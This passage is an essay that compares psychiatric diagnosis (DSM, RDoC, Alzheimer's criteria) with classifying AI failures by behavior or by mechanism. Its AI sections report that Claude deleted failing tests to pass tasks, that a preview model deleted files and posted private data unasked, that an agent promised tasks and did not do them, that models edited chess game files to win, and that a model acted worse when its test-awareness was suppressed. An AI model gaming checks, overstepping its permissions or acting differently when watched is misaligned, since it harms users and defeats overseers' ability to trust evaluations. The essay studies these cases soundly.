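Cuthbert and Insel blame psychiatry's slow progress partly on its diagnoses, along with other causes such as the brain's complexity. The brain's fear circuits seem to play a part in several disorders, so a researcher with a promising idea about fear has to guess which diagnosis to test it on. Major depression seems to involve several mechanisms, including stress hormones, reward and emotion regulation. Cuthbert and Insel think this is partly why treatments aimed at a single mechanism often help only slightly and why the results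 are hard to replicate.

Grant reviewers expected researchers to use DSM diagnoses, so the search for biomarkers became circular. Suppose a blood test perfectly detects a harmful process present in 30 of every 100 people with depression, 30 of every 100 with an anxiety disorder, and no one else. A researcher who judges the test by how well it identifies depression will find that it misses 70% of depressed patients and flags many people with anxiety disorders, so he will probably abandon it even though it works.

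Michael First, a Columbia University psychiatrist, makes a more cautious version of the same complaint in *The six most essential questions in psychiatric diagnosis*. When DSM-III came out in 1980, many psychiatrists assumed that researchers would eventually find the biology behind its syndromes and replace the symptom lists with laboratory findings. Thirty years later, researchers had found no biomarker useful for diagnosis. First thinks this is mainly because mental disorders are much more complicated than anyone had expected, but he also thinks the DSM's categories are "at least partly to blame". If he is right, freeing researchers from the DSM would remove one obstacle, but the complexity of mental disorders would remain the largest.

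### The RDoC matrix

RDoC's planners started from normal functions, whereas research had usually started from diagnoses. NIMH held a workshop for each of the five original domains, where 30 to 40 experts decided which constructs to include. A construct needed strong evidence both that it was a real behavioral function and that a particular brain circuit or other biological system carried it out. The experts rejected several proposals that met only one requirement.

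The result was a large table, the RDoC matrix. Its rows are the constructs, grouped by domain. Its columns are seven kinds of measurement, called *units of analysis*: genes, molecules, cells, circuits, physiology, behavior and self-reports. NIMH added a separate column for *paradigms*, the established laboratory tasks for studying each construct.

Reward learning, a construct in the positive valence domain, is a good one to follow across the table. NIMH's *Reward Learning* defines it as the process by which organisms learn what predicts good outcomes and change their behavior when an outcome is new or better than expected. Psychologists often model this with two short equations:

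δ = *r* − *V*

new *V* = *V* + αδ

Here *V* is the reward a person expects, *r* is the reward she gets, and δ, the *prediction error*, is the difference between them. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much she adjusts her expectation.

Suppose Carla and David both expect an evening with friends to be worth 2 points out of 10. Carla rates the evening 10 but learns slowly, with α = 0.1, so her expectation rises to 2 + 0.1 × 8 = 2.8. David learns quickly, with α = 0.5, but rates the evening only 3.6, so his expectation rises to 2 + 0.5 × 1.6 = 2.8. Both still expect a dull time and may tell a doctor that they have lost interest in going out. A DSM clinician would record the same symptom for both, although Carla has trouble learning from rewards and David has trouble enjoying them. After ten such evenings, Carla's expectation would be about 7.2 and David's about 3.6.

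Researchers can study reward learning in every column of the matrix:

| Unit of analysis | Example for reward learning |
|---|---|
| Genes | Variants that affect the brain's response to dopamine |
| Molecules | Dopamine, a chemical that carries signals between brain cells |
| Cells | Dopamine-producing cells that fire faster when a reward is better than expected |
| Circuits | Connections from those cells to the striatum, deep in the brain, and to the prefrontal cortex |
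| Physiology | The brain's electrical response to winning or losing, recorded from the scalp |
| Behavior | How far a person's choices shift toward the option that pays more often |
| Self-reports | Answers to questions about pleasure and motivation |

A project listed on Grantome, a database of research grants, shows what this means for choosing patients. Its researchers planned to give a reward-learning task to 160 people seeking treatment at three mood disorder clinics. In tasks of this kind, participants repeatedly say which of two very similar images they have just seen. Correct answers for one image earn money more often, so most people gradually start to favor it. The researchers planned to invite 80 of the 160 back for tests of their molecules, circuits and physiology, with equal numbers from each fifth of the normal range of scores. A study in Physician's Weekly also recruited people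 by performance rather than diagnosis. It measured prediction errors with scalp recordings and brain scans to see whether these errors predicted how symptoms would develop. Of its 80 patients, 58 had depression and 22 had bipolar disorder, two groups that a conventional study would probably have separated.

### The seven pillars and Insel's announcement

Cuthbert and Insel list seven "pillars" that distinguish RDoC from the DSM. RDoC starts from normal functions, which can go wrong at either end of their range. For instance, too much fear can be disabling, and a complete lack of it may be linked to aggression. Small disruptions might have little effect until they reach a tipping point. Researchers therefore need measures that work for both healthy and ill people, and doctors could then choose cut-offs for treatment as they do for blood pressure.

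Under other RDoC pillars, researchers can recruit everyone who attends a clinic and group them by any unit of analysis, such as a memory score. Behavior and biology carry equal weight. RDoC covers only constructs with solid evidence, so it does not aim to include everything in the DSM. NIMH can revise it freely because no insurance payments or court cases depend on it.

Insel was less measured in public. On April 29, 2013, a few weeks before DSM-5 came out, he announced in *Transforming Diagnosis* (Insel, 2013) that NIMH would be "re-orienting its research away from DSM categories". He wrote that the DSM was at best a dictionary, and that diagnosing by symptom was like classifying heart disease by the type of chest pain. He compared rejecting a biomarker because it didn't match a DSM category to rejecting electrocardiograms because many patients with chest pain have normal ones. He assumed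 that mental disorders were biological disorders of brain circuits.

Insel also admitted that nobody could yet build a diagnostic system on biomarkers or cognitive tests, because the data did not exist. Critics focused on this admission. In its headline, Scientific American's *Psychiatry in Crisis!* described him as replacing psychiatry's bible "With Nothing". He soon signed a joint statement with the American Psychiatric Association's president-elect about their shared interests.

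When The Health Care Blog reposted the announcement, one reader objected that RDoC would never have solved general paralysis. He wrote that sorting people by an abnormal measurement could group diabetes, pregnancy and anorexia together, because all three can produce abnormal glucose tests. The comparison is unfair to the workshops, which required more than one shared measurement, but he has a point about causes. RDoC identifies which function has gone wrong, but many things can disrupt the same function. Researchers who had studied asylum patients this way might have found impaired memory and an exaggerated response to reward, but they would still have had to find the bacterium that caused the disease.

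NIMH has since moved away from Insel's version of RDoC. In *Revisiting the seven pillars of RDoC*, Morris, Sanislow and colleagues (2022) keep all seven principles but change the emphasis. They present RDoC as a source of findings for future diagnostic manuals. They worry that researchers rely too heavily on the matrix and that it could become as restrictive as the DSM, so they now treat its contents as examples and give more weight to child development and a person's environment.

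They also write that NIMH chose the phrase "units of analysis" over "levels" to avoid suggesting that biology is more basic than behavior. But Psychiatry at the Margins' *RDoC more than a decade later* points out that the 2010 article introducing RDoC did say "levels" and made brain circuits the main focus. The 2022 review never uses the phrase "brain disorder". The change seems sensible, but it weakens the comparison with general paralysis, since the later RDoC no longer includes the promise that the answer will be found in the brain.

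Morris and colleagues describe a study in which patients with various anxiety disorders imagined frightening scenes from their own lives while researchers measured their heart rate and startle responses. The researchers ranked the patients by how strongly their bodies reacted and divided them into five groups. Patients who reacted least tended to be the most impaired in daily life, and diagnosis was only modestly related to rank. Researchers who compared patients with a single diagnosis to healthy volunteers could easily have missed this.

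Morris and colleagues also count over a thousand papers from RDoC grants. The count is weak evidence that RDoC is right, since researchers may follow a framework because it brings funding. They raise this possibility and answer that funders in Europe support similar work. They also quote a critic, Berenbaum, on a limit of starting from biology that humans share with animals: "One cannot study in rats the belief that one is worthless".

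### Looking for causes inside AI models

The argument for classifying AI failures by mechanism also begins with treatment, since the two grapefruit chatbots gave the same wrong answer but needed different repairs. *M-CARE* adds a cause that lies outside the trained model. A chatbot may state falsehoods because its *system prompt*, the standing instructions a company gives it before any user types, pushes it to answer even when it is unsure. In that case the company could rewrite the prompt without changing the model.

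Knowing a cause might also help with failures that nobody has seen before. A developer can test for each bad behavior on a list, but a new behavior will not be on it. If the new behavior comes from a familiar cause, such as training that rewards pleasing answers, the developer may already know what to change. Similarly, doctors who could treat syphilis already had a drug for general paralysis.

Anthropic's "model psych" team, led by Jack Lindsey, looks for such causes inside the company's models. According to MATS's *Jack Lindsey*, the team studies how models represent personas, emotions and their own situation, and it checks Anthropic's production models for internal signs of deception or manipulation.

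In the podcast interview *AI "psychology," with Jack Lindsey* (2026), Lindsey described what researchers found when the model Claude cheated on very hard or impossible programming tasks. After failing several times, Claude would do something like delete the test that its code kept failing. In at least some of these cases, a pattern of activations that the researchers associate with desperation grew stronger after each failure. When they suppressed the pattern, Claude stopped cheating and said that it could not solve the task. When they strengthened it, Claude cheated more.

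Early versions of another model, Claude Mythos Preview, sometimes deleted files or posted private information publicly without being asked. Patterns associated with *positive* emotions rose before these actions, and when the researchers suppressed those patterns, the model was more likely to stop and reconsider. Someone who saw only the behavior might classify the deleted test and the deleted files together, as an AI destroying something it should have left alone. Lindsey's account suggests they had nearly opposite causes, and that a remedy for desperation might not fix the second problem.

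Third, Lindsey's team found activations that signal when a situation looks like a test. Suppressing them in one earlier model led to more bad behavior. Testers who recorded only what that model did would have overestimated how well it would behave outside tests.

The researchers used steering, so these findings are more than correlations. But Lindsey described them in conversation, without giving numbers, and "desperation" is the researchers' name for a pattern. The experiment supports the claim that the pattern contributes to cheating, though it does not show that a developer could build a whole classification from such patterns, or that the same pattern would explain cheating in another company's model.

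### The Four Shell Model

Lindsey's team looks for causes inside one company's models. Model Medicine, the discipline that Jeong proposes, also covers causes outside the model. Its theory of behavior, the Four Shell Model, borrows from genetics the idea that traits come from genes and environment together. At the center is the *Core*, the model's trained parameters, which Jeong compares to DNA. Around it are layers called *Shells*. The Hardware Shell is the equipment and software that run the model. The Hard Shell is its explicit instructions, both the rules for every agent in a system and the persona for one agent. The Soft Shell is everything else in its situation, including the conversation so far, its memory files and the tools it can use. (Jeong speaks of four shells but describes these three, two of them with subdivisions.)

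Jeong tested the theory with a simulated economy in which AI agents traded, formed alliances and tried to survive. The 720 agents ran on four models. An agent's model was the strongest predictor of its survival. The language of the simulation had no significant effect alone, but its effect differed between models (*p* = 0.039). Mistral, a small open model, survived 95% of the time with a "Citizen" persona and 15% as a "Merchant", while Anthropic's Claude Haiku did about equally well with any persona.

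The practical lesson is plausible. A company whose chatbot misbehaves should find out whether the fault lies in the model, the instructions or the combination before it pays for retraining. The statistics are less convincing. The language interaction is only just significant at the usual 0.05 threshold. Jeong defines a Persona Sensitivity Index as the difference between a model's best and worst survival rates, which cannot exceed 100 percentage points, but reports an index of 950 for Mistral.

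### M-CARE and its twenty cases

*M-CARE* applies the theory to individual failures. Each case report describes a failure on four axes: the Core, the Shell, the fit between the two, and the context. Jeong took the idea of axes from DSM-III, which rated patients on several scales alongside the diagnosis. The report then assigns the case to one or more of five categories:

| Category | Cases | Supposed cause | Example |
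|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF performance artifacts | 7 | Training that rewards seeming competent and agreeable | An agent promises to do tasks and then doesn't do them |
| Shell-Core override pathology | 4 | Instructions that override the model's usual behavior | A cooperative model turns competitive when told to win |
| Context and memory conditions | 2 | The model's handling of what it knows and remembers | An agent stays confident as it loses track of its context |
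| Core identity and plasticity | 3 | How easily the trained model's behavior shifts | A model behaves differently in English and Korean |
| Stress, methodology and boundary conditions | 5 | No common cause | Models edit the game's files to win at chess |

The counts add up to 21 because one case is in two categories. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of post-training that rewards the replies people prefer.

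*M-CARE*'s main example of why mechanisms matter is a pair of models that look equally rigid. One does not depart from its instructions, supposedly because it complies with them too strictly. The other does not ask what an ambiguous instruction means, supposedly because its training treated asking questions as a sign of incompetence. Jeong says the classification separates them.

Mechanism mostly does not separate the two cases. Both are in the RLHF category, and the paper's table gives the same kind of cause for each, since human raters rewarded obedience in one case and apparent confidence in the other. The only difference is that the first case is also listed under override. Both reports also come from the same model, an agent called Hazel_OC that posted accounts of its own behavior on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The paper also places the two conditions at opposite ends of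 a scale of compliance, which is hard to reconcile with their looking alike.

Eight of the 20 cases, including five of the seven in the RLHF category, come from an agent called Hazel_OC. It reported that over 30 days it received 76 ambiguous instructions, asked about none of them, and guessed right 54% of the time. It also supplied the explanation that RLHF penalizes visible uncertainty. After someone added a rule about asking for clarification, the agent reported no reworked tasks for ten days. The rule may be a useful fix, but it would probably have worked whatever the cause. Jeong acknowledges that the agent's accounts may be inaccurate and that several of its "conditions" may be parts of one behavioral profile.

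The classification is therefore only partly based on mechanism. Five cases are together because they didn't fit elsewhere or taught a lesson about method, and the RLHF cases rest on a reasonable guess about training that no one tested by training the same model with and without RLHF. *M-CARE* is open about how weak its evidence is. It grades each case on four levels:

- **Level 1**, self-reports and anecdotes: eight cases
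- **Level 2**, structured observation with partial controls: 11 cases
- **Level 3**, a controlled experiment that changes one thing: one case
- **Level 4**, replication by an independent group: none

The Level 3 case tested whether instructions alone could change how a model plays a game. Two copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 repeatedly chose whether to cooperate or betray each other. If both cooperated, each got 3 points, and if both betrayed, each got 1. Without special instructions, they cooperated in about 95% of rounds over ten matches. Jeong then told one copy to "Win first, be aggressive, be decisive" and the other never to lose, and mutual betrayal became the usual result. Only the instructions had changed, so they must have caused the difference. This may not be a disorder, since a model that plays to win when told to win is following its instructions.

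Jeong repeated the test in four other games and ranked the influence of instructions from 0.75 in the cooperation game down to 0.10 in chess. The ranking depends heavily on how Jeong rescaled the results. A rise of 24 percentage points in the share of drawn chess games became an index of 0.10, while a rise of 22 points in the share of ambitious clues in the word game Codenames became 0.35. Jeong warns that the numbers are not comparable across games but calls the ranking robust. The paper gives no reason why the larger change should count as the smaller influence.

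### When the label names an unproven cause

The DSM included causes that nobody had established even before its 1968 definition of depressive neurosis. The 1952 manual called many disorders "reactions", such as schizophrenic reaction and depressive reaction. The word came from the psychiatrist Adolf Meyer, who saw mental illness as a person's response to the circumstances of his life. If a patient could not move an arm and doctors found no physical reason, he might be diagnosed with a "conversion reaction". According to the manual, an impulse that would otherwise have made him anxious had been turned into a bodily symptom. The 1968 edition dropped the word "reaction" from most diagnoses but still described neuroses as anxiety that a patient either feels or unconsciously controls, for example by conversion.

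Any doctor could see that the arm did not move, but nobody could observe the conversion. The same 1952 manual listed brain disorders due to syphilis, a cause researchers had seen under a microscope, alongside disorders whose causes psychiatrists had inferred from theory. The DSM dropped such theories in its third edition, but the current manual still gives "conversion disorder" as an alternative name for the condition.

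"RLHF performance artifact" could become a label of the same kind. It sounds like a finding about training, and a developer who reads it in an incident report may start changing how raters score replies. *M-CARE*'s evidence levels improve on the early DSM, which had none. But they grade only how well someone observed the behavior, so a carefully controlled study of flattery could earn a high level while its explanation remained a guess. Separate grades for the behavior and its cause would show readers which part they can rely on.

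## The case for keeping both classifications

If a company can grade a behavior and its supposed cause separately in an incident report, it can also classify them separately. For example, it could file the same wrong answer about grapefruit under both "unsafe medical advice" and "training that rewards agreement". People who want psychiatry to keep both kinds of classification may have any of three arrangements in mind.

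A *division of labor* gives clinicians the symptom-based categories and researchers the mechanism-based ones. Psychiatrists can treat depression while neuroscientists study reward learning, without settling which grouping is right. *Linkage* means recording each case in both schemes, so the clinic that diagnoses depression also measures how quickly the patient learns from rewards. *Succession* treats a symptom category as a placeholder that doctors revise or drop when they find a cause, as they did with general paralysis.

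A division of labor is the easiest to arrange, but it can keep laboratory findings from helping patients. Carla and David reported the same loss of interest, but only Carla learned slowly from rewards. Suppose researchers found a drug that helped slow learners. If Carla's file listed only "major depression," her doctor could not tell whether to prescribe it. Linkage would solve that problem, but everyone would need an extra test. Succession needs linkage too, because researchers can discover that one symptom category contains two diseases only by recording symptoms and causes in the same patients.

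### Hempel's forecast

The philosopher Carl Hempel gave the classic argument for replacing one kind of classification with another in a 1959 address to the American Psychopathological Association. Cooper and Blashfield's *The Myth of Hempel and the DSM-III* examines the argument part by part. Hempel thought that a science begins by describing things and goes on to explain and predict them. Description requires terms that all researchers apply in the same way, so he recommended *operational definitions*, which supply a test for whether a term applies. For example, one mineral is harder than another if it scratches the other. He expected categories based on observable features to give way to categories based on theoretical concepts as theories developed. He also thought that dimensions might replace categories in psychiatry, as they often had in other sciences.

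One of Hempel's examples was the 1952 manual's definition of conversion reaction, in which an impulse turns into a bodily symptom. He complained that many psychoanalytic concepts lacked clear criteria, but he did not object to a definition that referred to something unobservable. He compared the terms in it to "gravitational field", which also has a meaning only within a theory. The comparison was generous to psychoanalysis, because psychiatrists could not calculate anything from a converted impulse the way physicists could calculate a planet's future position from a gravitational field.

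Aubrey Lewis, the most influential British psychiatrist of the period, drew a different lesson in the discussion. He said that everyone would like a classification based on theory, but that no existing psychiatric theory was good enough, so classifications for international use should stay descriptive. He attributed the point about existing theories to Hempel, who had not made it. In effect, Lewis proposed a temporary division of labor, in which classifications for public use would stay descriptive until a theory was good enough to base them on.

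Cooper and Blashfield reject as a myth the claim, made by many later writers, that Hempel inspired DSM-III. The psychiatrists who wrote the criteria on which Spitzer modeled DSM-III neither attended Hempel's talk nor cited it, and Spitzer denied that it influenced him. Cooper and Blashfield trace the "three symptoms out of five" style of definition to Mandel Cohen, a Harvard psychiatrist who had worked on rheumatic heart disease, a field in which doctors already used such lists. The DSM's long reliance on symptoms doesn't refute Hempel, because he expected theory-based categories to follow successful theories, and psychiatrists still lack such theories for most mental disorders.

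A more recent argument for succession is that some existing categories are already close to the truth. Tsou (2016), in *Natural kinds, psychiatric classification and the history of the DSM*, argues that schizophrenia and depression are natural classes, each with a set of stable biological mechanisms, and that a causal classification would capture them better. Anand Kumar, a psychiatrist who helped plan the next DSM, writes in Nautilus' *I’m Part of the Team Writing the Next Bible of Psychiatry* that both diagnoses probably contain several subgroups that look alike but develop in different ways. Succession would mostly add causes to the familiar diagnoses if Tsou is right, but would split them up if Kumar is right.

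### Improving a classification step by step

Hasok Chang, a philosopher of science, used the history of the thermometer to show how people can improve a measurement without starting with a correct one. Early investigators had only their own sense of hot and cold, and they trusted the first instruments because the liquid rose when things felt hotter. Later they used the instruments to correct their senses. For example, if you hold one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then put both in lukewarm water, it will feel cool to the first hand and warm to the second, but a thermometer will show a single temperature. Chang calls this process *epistemic iteration*, in which each stage of knowledge relies on the previous one and then corrects it.

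Kendler (2009), in *An historical framework for psychiatric nosology*, applies the idea to psychiatric diagnosis (*nosology* is the classification of diseases). He points out that iteration began as a mathematical method, and that a good one reaches the right answer from very different starting points. To find the square root of 2, for example, take any positive guess *x* and repeat

new *x* = (*x* + 2/*x*) / 2

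Starting from 1, the guesses are 1.5, 1.4167 and 1.4142. Starting from 10, a terrible guess, they are 5.1, 2.75, 1.74, 1.44, 1.4145 and 1.4142.

Psychiatry needs a method that can recover from a bad start, because the DSM's starting point was partly an accident. In the 1930s, psychiatrists in Heidelberg emphasized certain symptoms of schizophrenia, such as hearing voices that talk to each other or comment on the patient's actions. One of them, Willy Mayer-Gross, was Jewish and fled to London, where he taught the Heidelberg view. John Wing later built these symptoms into a standard interview. Spitzer read that interviewers could rate them very reliably, so he and his colleagues included them in the research criteria that DSM-III's criteria were based on. Kendler imagines rerunning the last 10,000 years a thousand times. He expects that chemists would arrive at the same periodic table nearly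 every time and that doctors would identify insulin-dependent diabetes fairly consistently, but he is much less confident that generalized anxiety disorder or narcissistic personality disorder would reappear.

Kendler argues that the starting point won't matter in the end if each revision improves on the last. That condition is hard to meet in psychiatry. Anyone can check an estimate of the square root of 2 by squaring it, but psychiatrists don't agree on what would count as an improvement. Kraepelin judged categories by the course of the illness, while Eugen Bleuler looked for deeper abnormalities behind the symptoms of schizophrenia. Kendler compares them to early botanists who disagreed about whether to sort plants by their fruits or by their general shape. If one committee revises schizophrenia to better predict the course of illness, and the next revises it to match genetic findings,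 later committees could keep switching between the two aims indefinitely. Kendler therefore makes his argument conditional on a stable consensus about how to approach psychiatric illness.

Even with an agreed standard, small improvements can end at a classification that any minor change would make worse, although a very different one would be better. Psychiatrists who adjusted their categories one symptom at a time would never have grouped general paralysis, with its delusions of wealth, with tabes dorsalis, a disorder of walking. Doctors first connected the two because patients with either illness often had a history of syphilis, and laboratory workers later confirmed the link by finding that the same bacterium caused both. Improving a symptom-based classification requires findings from outside it, which is a good reason to record both symptoms and mechanisms.

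### Coordinated pluralism

Jacqueline Sullivan, a philosopher of neuroscience, argues for keeping several approaches without assuming that one of them will prevail. She worries that two laboratories may both say they study working memory but use tasks that make different demands on participants. Their results then describe different things under one name, and neither team may notice. Sullivan proposes a *coordinated pluralism*, in which researchers keep their different methods but work together on shared concepts and tasks, and projects such as RDoC borrow from each other's strengths.

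Coordination requires more than tolerating each other's schemes. If two AI companies each announced that they had found a "deception feature" in their models, Sullivan's approach would have each run its method on the other's model, using the same conversations, before anyone combined the results or used the same name for both features. Without that step, having two classifications would only add labels. The risk is that the shared tasks become compulsory, as NIMH came to fear its own matrix would.

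### What psychiatry has done so far

In May 2013, two weeks after Insel announced that NIMH would move away from DSM categories, he and Jeffrey Lieberman, president-elect of the American Psychiatric Association, issued a joint statement. They described the DSM, together with the World Health Organization's classification, as the best information available for clinical diagnosis. They called the DSM and RDoC complementary, said that the categories practitioners could use were no longer enough for researchers, and suggested that RDoC findings might enter later editions of the DSM. This left clinical diagnosis to the existing categories and research to RDoC, and the clinical part of that arrangement has lasted. Nine years later, Morris and colleagues wrote that existing criteria remained the standard for clinical use while research that might change them continued.

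The roadmap that the American Psychiatric Association published in January 2026 goes further, toward linkage. It proposes four domains for assessing each patient, and a subcommittee led by the psychiatrist Dost Öngür illustrates them with a single case. Psychiatric Times' *The Future DSM* (2026), an article by Aftab, describes the patient:

| Domain | What a clinician would record | The subcommittee's patient |
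|---|---|---|
| Contextual factors | Social and economic circumstances, development, other illnesses, daily functioning, quality of life | Low income, a threatened job, physical abuse in childhood, irritable bowel syndrome |
| Biological factors | Any measure of the brain or body, including genes, scans and cognitive tests | An overreactive amygdala, a brain region involved in responding to threats |
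| Diagnoses | A broad category or a specific diagnosis, depending on how much the clinician knows | Prolonged grief disorder, PTSD with dissociative symptoms (feeling detached from oneself or one's surroundings), and alcohol use disorder, each with a severity rating |
| Features shared across diagnoses | Common problems that may not need a diagnosis of their own | Anxiety |

In the example as Aftab reports it, this patient would have the same three diagnoses without the scan. The biological entry isn't obviously the cause of her illness, because the childhood abuse listed under context could have caused both the overreactive amygdala and the PTSD. The four domains therefore don't divide neatly into symptoms and mechanisms, and a clinician looking for causes would have to read at least two of them together.

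Aftab welcomes the redesign but thinks the manual must explain how each part should guide treatment, or clinicians will have little reason to fill it in. He calls the lack of a domain for psychological factors, such as personality traits and attachment patterns, an "inexcusable oversight". He also wants the manual to explain its thresholds and show how strong the evidence for each diagnosis is, since a well-studied diagnosis like schizophrenia and a poorly validated one now look equally well supported. Spitzer said that his team required five symptoms for depression because "4 seemed like not enough and 6 seemed like too much".

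Aftab is a pluralist. He regards the DSM as a "good enough" common language that already coexists with other classifications, and he would include HiTOP in the DSM's appendix. But DSM-5 put its scales for symptoms shared across disorders in a back section, and the committee notes that readers often took them to be optional.

An earlier attempt at linkage had a different problem. The editor John Miller observes in *Updating the DSM* (Psychiatric Times, 2026) that the four domains resemble the axes on which clinicians rated patients from 1980 until DSM-5 dropped them. One axis, the Global Assessment of Functioning, gave each patient a single number for symptoms and functioning together. A low score could mean that a patient had severe symptoms or could not hold a job, and a reader could not tell which.

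Nearly everything in the roadmap is still a proposal. The committee, which the association's board set up in 2024, has published its ideas but has not changed any diagnosis, and clinicians still use DSM-5-TR. Its chair, Maria Oquendo, says in Penn Medicine's *Rethinking the Thinking on Mental Illness Diagnosis* that its task is strategy, not the criteria for particular diagnoses. Psychiatric Times (2026) reported in January that officials could not estimate a release date. By June, Psychiatric Times' *New Name, New Path for Psychiatry* (2026) presented "Diagnostic and Scientific Manual" as settled, although the American Psychiatric Association had only suggested it. According to the same report, the next edition may not be called DSM-6. Kumar, who left the committee in August 2026, expects the new edition only "in the coming years". He told Hughes-Castleberry, in *'Now you actually have a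 blood test'*, that diagnosis was "still going to remain clinical".

A July 2026 article in Psychiatric Times argues that the committee has largely overlooked validity and should ask whether the diagnoses are real before adding biomarkers or social factors to them. That objection is strong if the new fields are recorded but never used. But researchers would find out that a diagnosis wasn't real by recording symptoms and biology in the same patients, so the article's proposal to settle validity first may be impossible.

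### What happened to Rett syndrome

Replacing a symptom-based diagnosis with a mechanism-based one can harm patients even when the science is right. Rett syndrome is a rare genetic disorder, mostly affecting girls, in which a child who seemed to be developing normally loses speech and the use of her hands. The DSM used to list it with autism. Researchers then traced it to a gene, and DSM-5 left it out. *Initial Strategy for the Future of DSM* (Andy, 2026), a forum post that quotes the committee's overview paper at length, reports that some American insurers afterward stopped paying to treat the psychiatric symptoms of girls with Rett syndrome.

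The girls' symptoms and the treatments that might help them had not changed, but the insurers took the discovery of a cause as proof that the problem was no longer psychiatric. The committee worries that the same could happen with Alzheimer's disease, leaving psychiatry with only the disorders that nobody understands. Under linkage, a girl's record would name the gene and also list her anxiety or sleeplessness as conditions to treat.

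The committee also hopes to update the manual about once a year. Annual revision is closer to Kendler's model than the old pattern of a new edition every decade or two, but insurers and courts would have many more changes to react to.

### Cancer: organ and mutation

Cancer doctors have found mechanisms for many tumors but still classify them by organ as well, partly because the same mutation can respond differently to a drug in different organs. Vemurafenib blocks an overactive form of BRAF, a protein that drives cells to divide. The mutation responsible occurs in about half of melanomas (skin cancers) and roughly a tenth of colorectal cancers. Given alone, the drug works much better against melanomas with the mutation than against colorectal cancers with it. Doctors who classified tumors only by mutation would expect it to work on both.

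In the trial that led US regulators to approve vemurafenib in 2011, tumors shrank substantially in about 48% of melanoma patients who took the drug, compared with 5% of those on older chemotherapy. All the patients in both groups had the mutation. The oncologist Scott Kopetz and his colleagues later gave vemurafenib to 21 people whose colorectal cancers had the same mutation, and only one responded.

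Laboratory work explained the difference. When the drug blocks BRAF in a colorectal cancer cell, the cell quickly turns on another growth signal through a receptor called EGFR. Melanoma cells have little EGFR, so they mostly can't get around the drug this way. Doctors then tried blocking both proteins in colorectal cancer, and about 20% of patients responded in the main trial, compared with 2% on the standard treatment.

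Doctors knew where a tumor had started long before they knew about EGFR, and that label marked a difference that no list of mechanisms yet contained. A supporter of classifying by mechanism could argue that the organ was only a stand-in for EGFR and that doctors can now drop it, but the label may still mark a difference missing from the list. Blocking both proteins helps a smaller share of colorectal patients than vemurafenib alone does of melanoma patients. The trials enrolled different kinds of patients, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the known mechanisms don't yet account for everything that makes a colorectal tumor different.

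Classifying by organ alone would be just as bad. Vemurafenib doesn't help people whose melanomas lack the BRAF mutation, and it can speed up the growth of cells without the mutation. The two classifications don't conflict here, since a tumor can be both a melanoma and BRAF-mutated, and a doctor choosing a drug needs to know both.

### Alzheimer's disease: when the verdicts conflict

Elena, a hypothetical 65-year-old, has an excellent memory. She volunteers for a study, and a test shows a buildup of amyloid in her brain. Amyloid and tau are the two abnormal proteins that mark Alzheimer's disease. Whether she has the disease depends on which criteria her doctor follows.

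In 2024 an Alzheimer's Association workgroup published criteria that define Alzheimer's disease by its biology. Under these criteria, an abnormal result on any of the main tests is enough for a diagnosis, so Elena has the disease at its first stage, before symptoms. Later that year the International Working Group, a panel of dementia researchers, defended a definition that generally requires both biomarkers and symptoms, under which Elena is "at risk". The group makes an exception for people who are almost certain to become ill, such as carriers of certain rare mutations, and calls their condition presymptomatic.

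The workgroup's best argument is that doctors diagnose other diseases before the patient has symptoms. A woman with a small breast tumor has cancer, and a man with high blood sugar has diabetes, even if both feel well. The International Working Group replies that most people in Elena's position will never develop dementia. The biostatisticians Ron Brookmeyer and Nada Abdalla estimated in 2018 that a 65-year-old woman with amyloid and no other sign of the disease has about a 29% chance of developing Alzheimer's dementia in her lifetime. For a woman of 90 the chance is about 8%, largely because she is likely to die of something else first. The comparison with cancer is also weaker than the workgroup needs, since many men with early prostate cancer die of something else too.

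Both groups can accept the same facts about Elena: the amyloid, the good memory and the risk. They disagree about what "Alzheimer's disease" means, which matters because a diagnosis could frighten her, affect her insurance or lead her to seek a drug that can cause bleeding in the brain. The workgroup limits these harms by advising against testing people without symptoms outside research. Kumar's description of current practice is closer to the International Working Group's position. In his account, doctors call the diagnosis definitive only after a patient whose thinking has declined also tests positive.

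Two classifications can differ without conflicting if their labels can both be true and people use them for different purposes, or together. They conflict when they define the same word differently and someone has to make a yes-or-no decision based on it. Elena's doctor could avoid the word by writing "amyloid present, no symptoms". That would settle how to describe her condition, but he would still have to decide whether to offer treatment, and only a trial in people like her could show whether it would do more good than harm.

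### An incident record with two fields

Most AI failures are more like the melanoma than like Elena. Here is how a company might record the two grapefruit conversations if it kept behavior and suspected mechanism apart:

| Field | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior | Told a user that an unsafe drug combination was safe | Told a user that an unsafe drug combination was safe |
| Evidence for the behavior | Strong: full transcript, two reviewers agree | Strong: full transcript, two reviewers agree |
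| Suspected mechanism | Too little training text about the drug | Post-training that rewarded agreeing with users |
| Evidence for the mechanism | Moderate: gives the wrong answer however the question is worded, and a search of the training text finds almost nothing on the drug | Weak: answers correctly when asked neutrally, but nobody has retrained it without the reward |

The behavior field is identical for the two models, so the company can count the incidents together and give both users the same warning. The mechanism fields differ, so engineers look for the fix in a different place for each model. The evidence for Model B's mechanism is graded weak, so they know to run an experiment before they pay for retraining. If the experiment contradicts the recorded mechanism, they can correct that field without changing the incident count. *M-CARE* already records a failure and its possible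 sources on separate axes, though it grades only the evidence for the behavior.

Psychiatry's experience suggests some rules for such a form. The two grades should never be combined into one score, which was the mistake of the Global Assessment of Functioning. "Unknown" should be an acceptable entry for the mechanism, as "undiagnosed" was for Robins and Guze. The behavior should also stay on file after engineers find the mechanism, so that users don't lose out as the girls with Rett syndrome did.

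A model with a problem like Elena's would be harder to record. Suppose a bank is testing Model C, and a probe for deception gives high scores in 400 of 10,000 test conversations. Reviewers read all the replies and find nothing deceptive. The model would have no fault under a classification based on behavior, though it may have a serious one under a classification based on mechanism.

The probe could give a false positive. Model C may represent deception only because a customer has pasted in a fraudulent email, which a bank would want it to detect. Steering offers a partial check. If strengthening the pattern makes Model C lie, the pattern can probably cause lies, though it may not do so in ordinary use.

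The clean test results are also weaker evidence than they look. If the true rate of deceptive replies is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent conversations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, so 10,000 clean conversations are compatible with a rate of up to about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a bank that handled a million conversations a day could get 300 deceptive replies a day from a model that had passed every test. The calculation also assumes that Model C behaves the same way in tests as with customers. Lindsey found that a model's activations can signal that it is being tested, which gives some reason to doubt this assumption.

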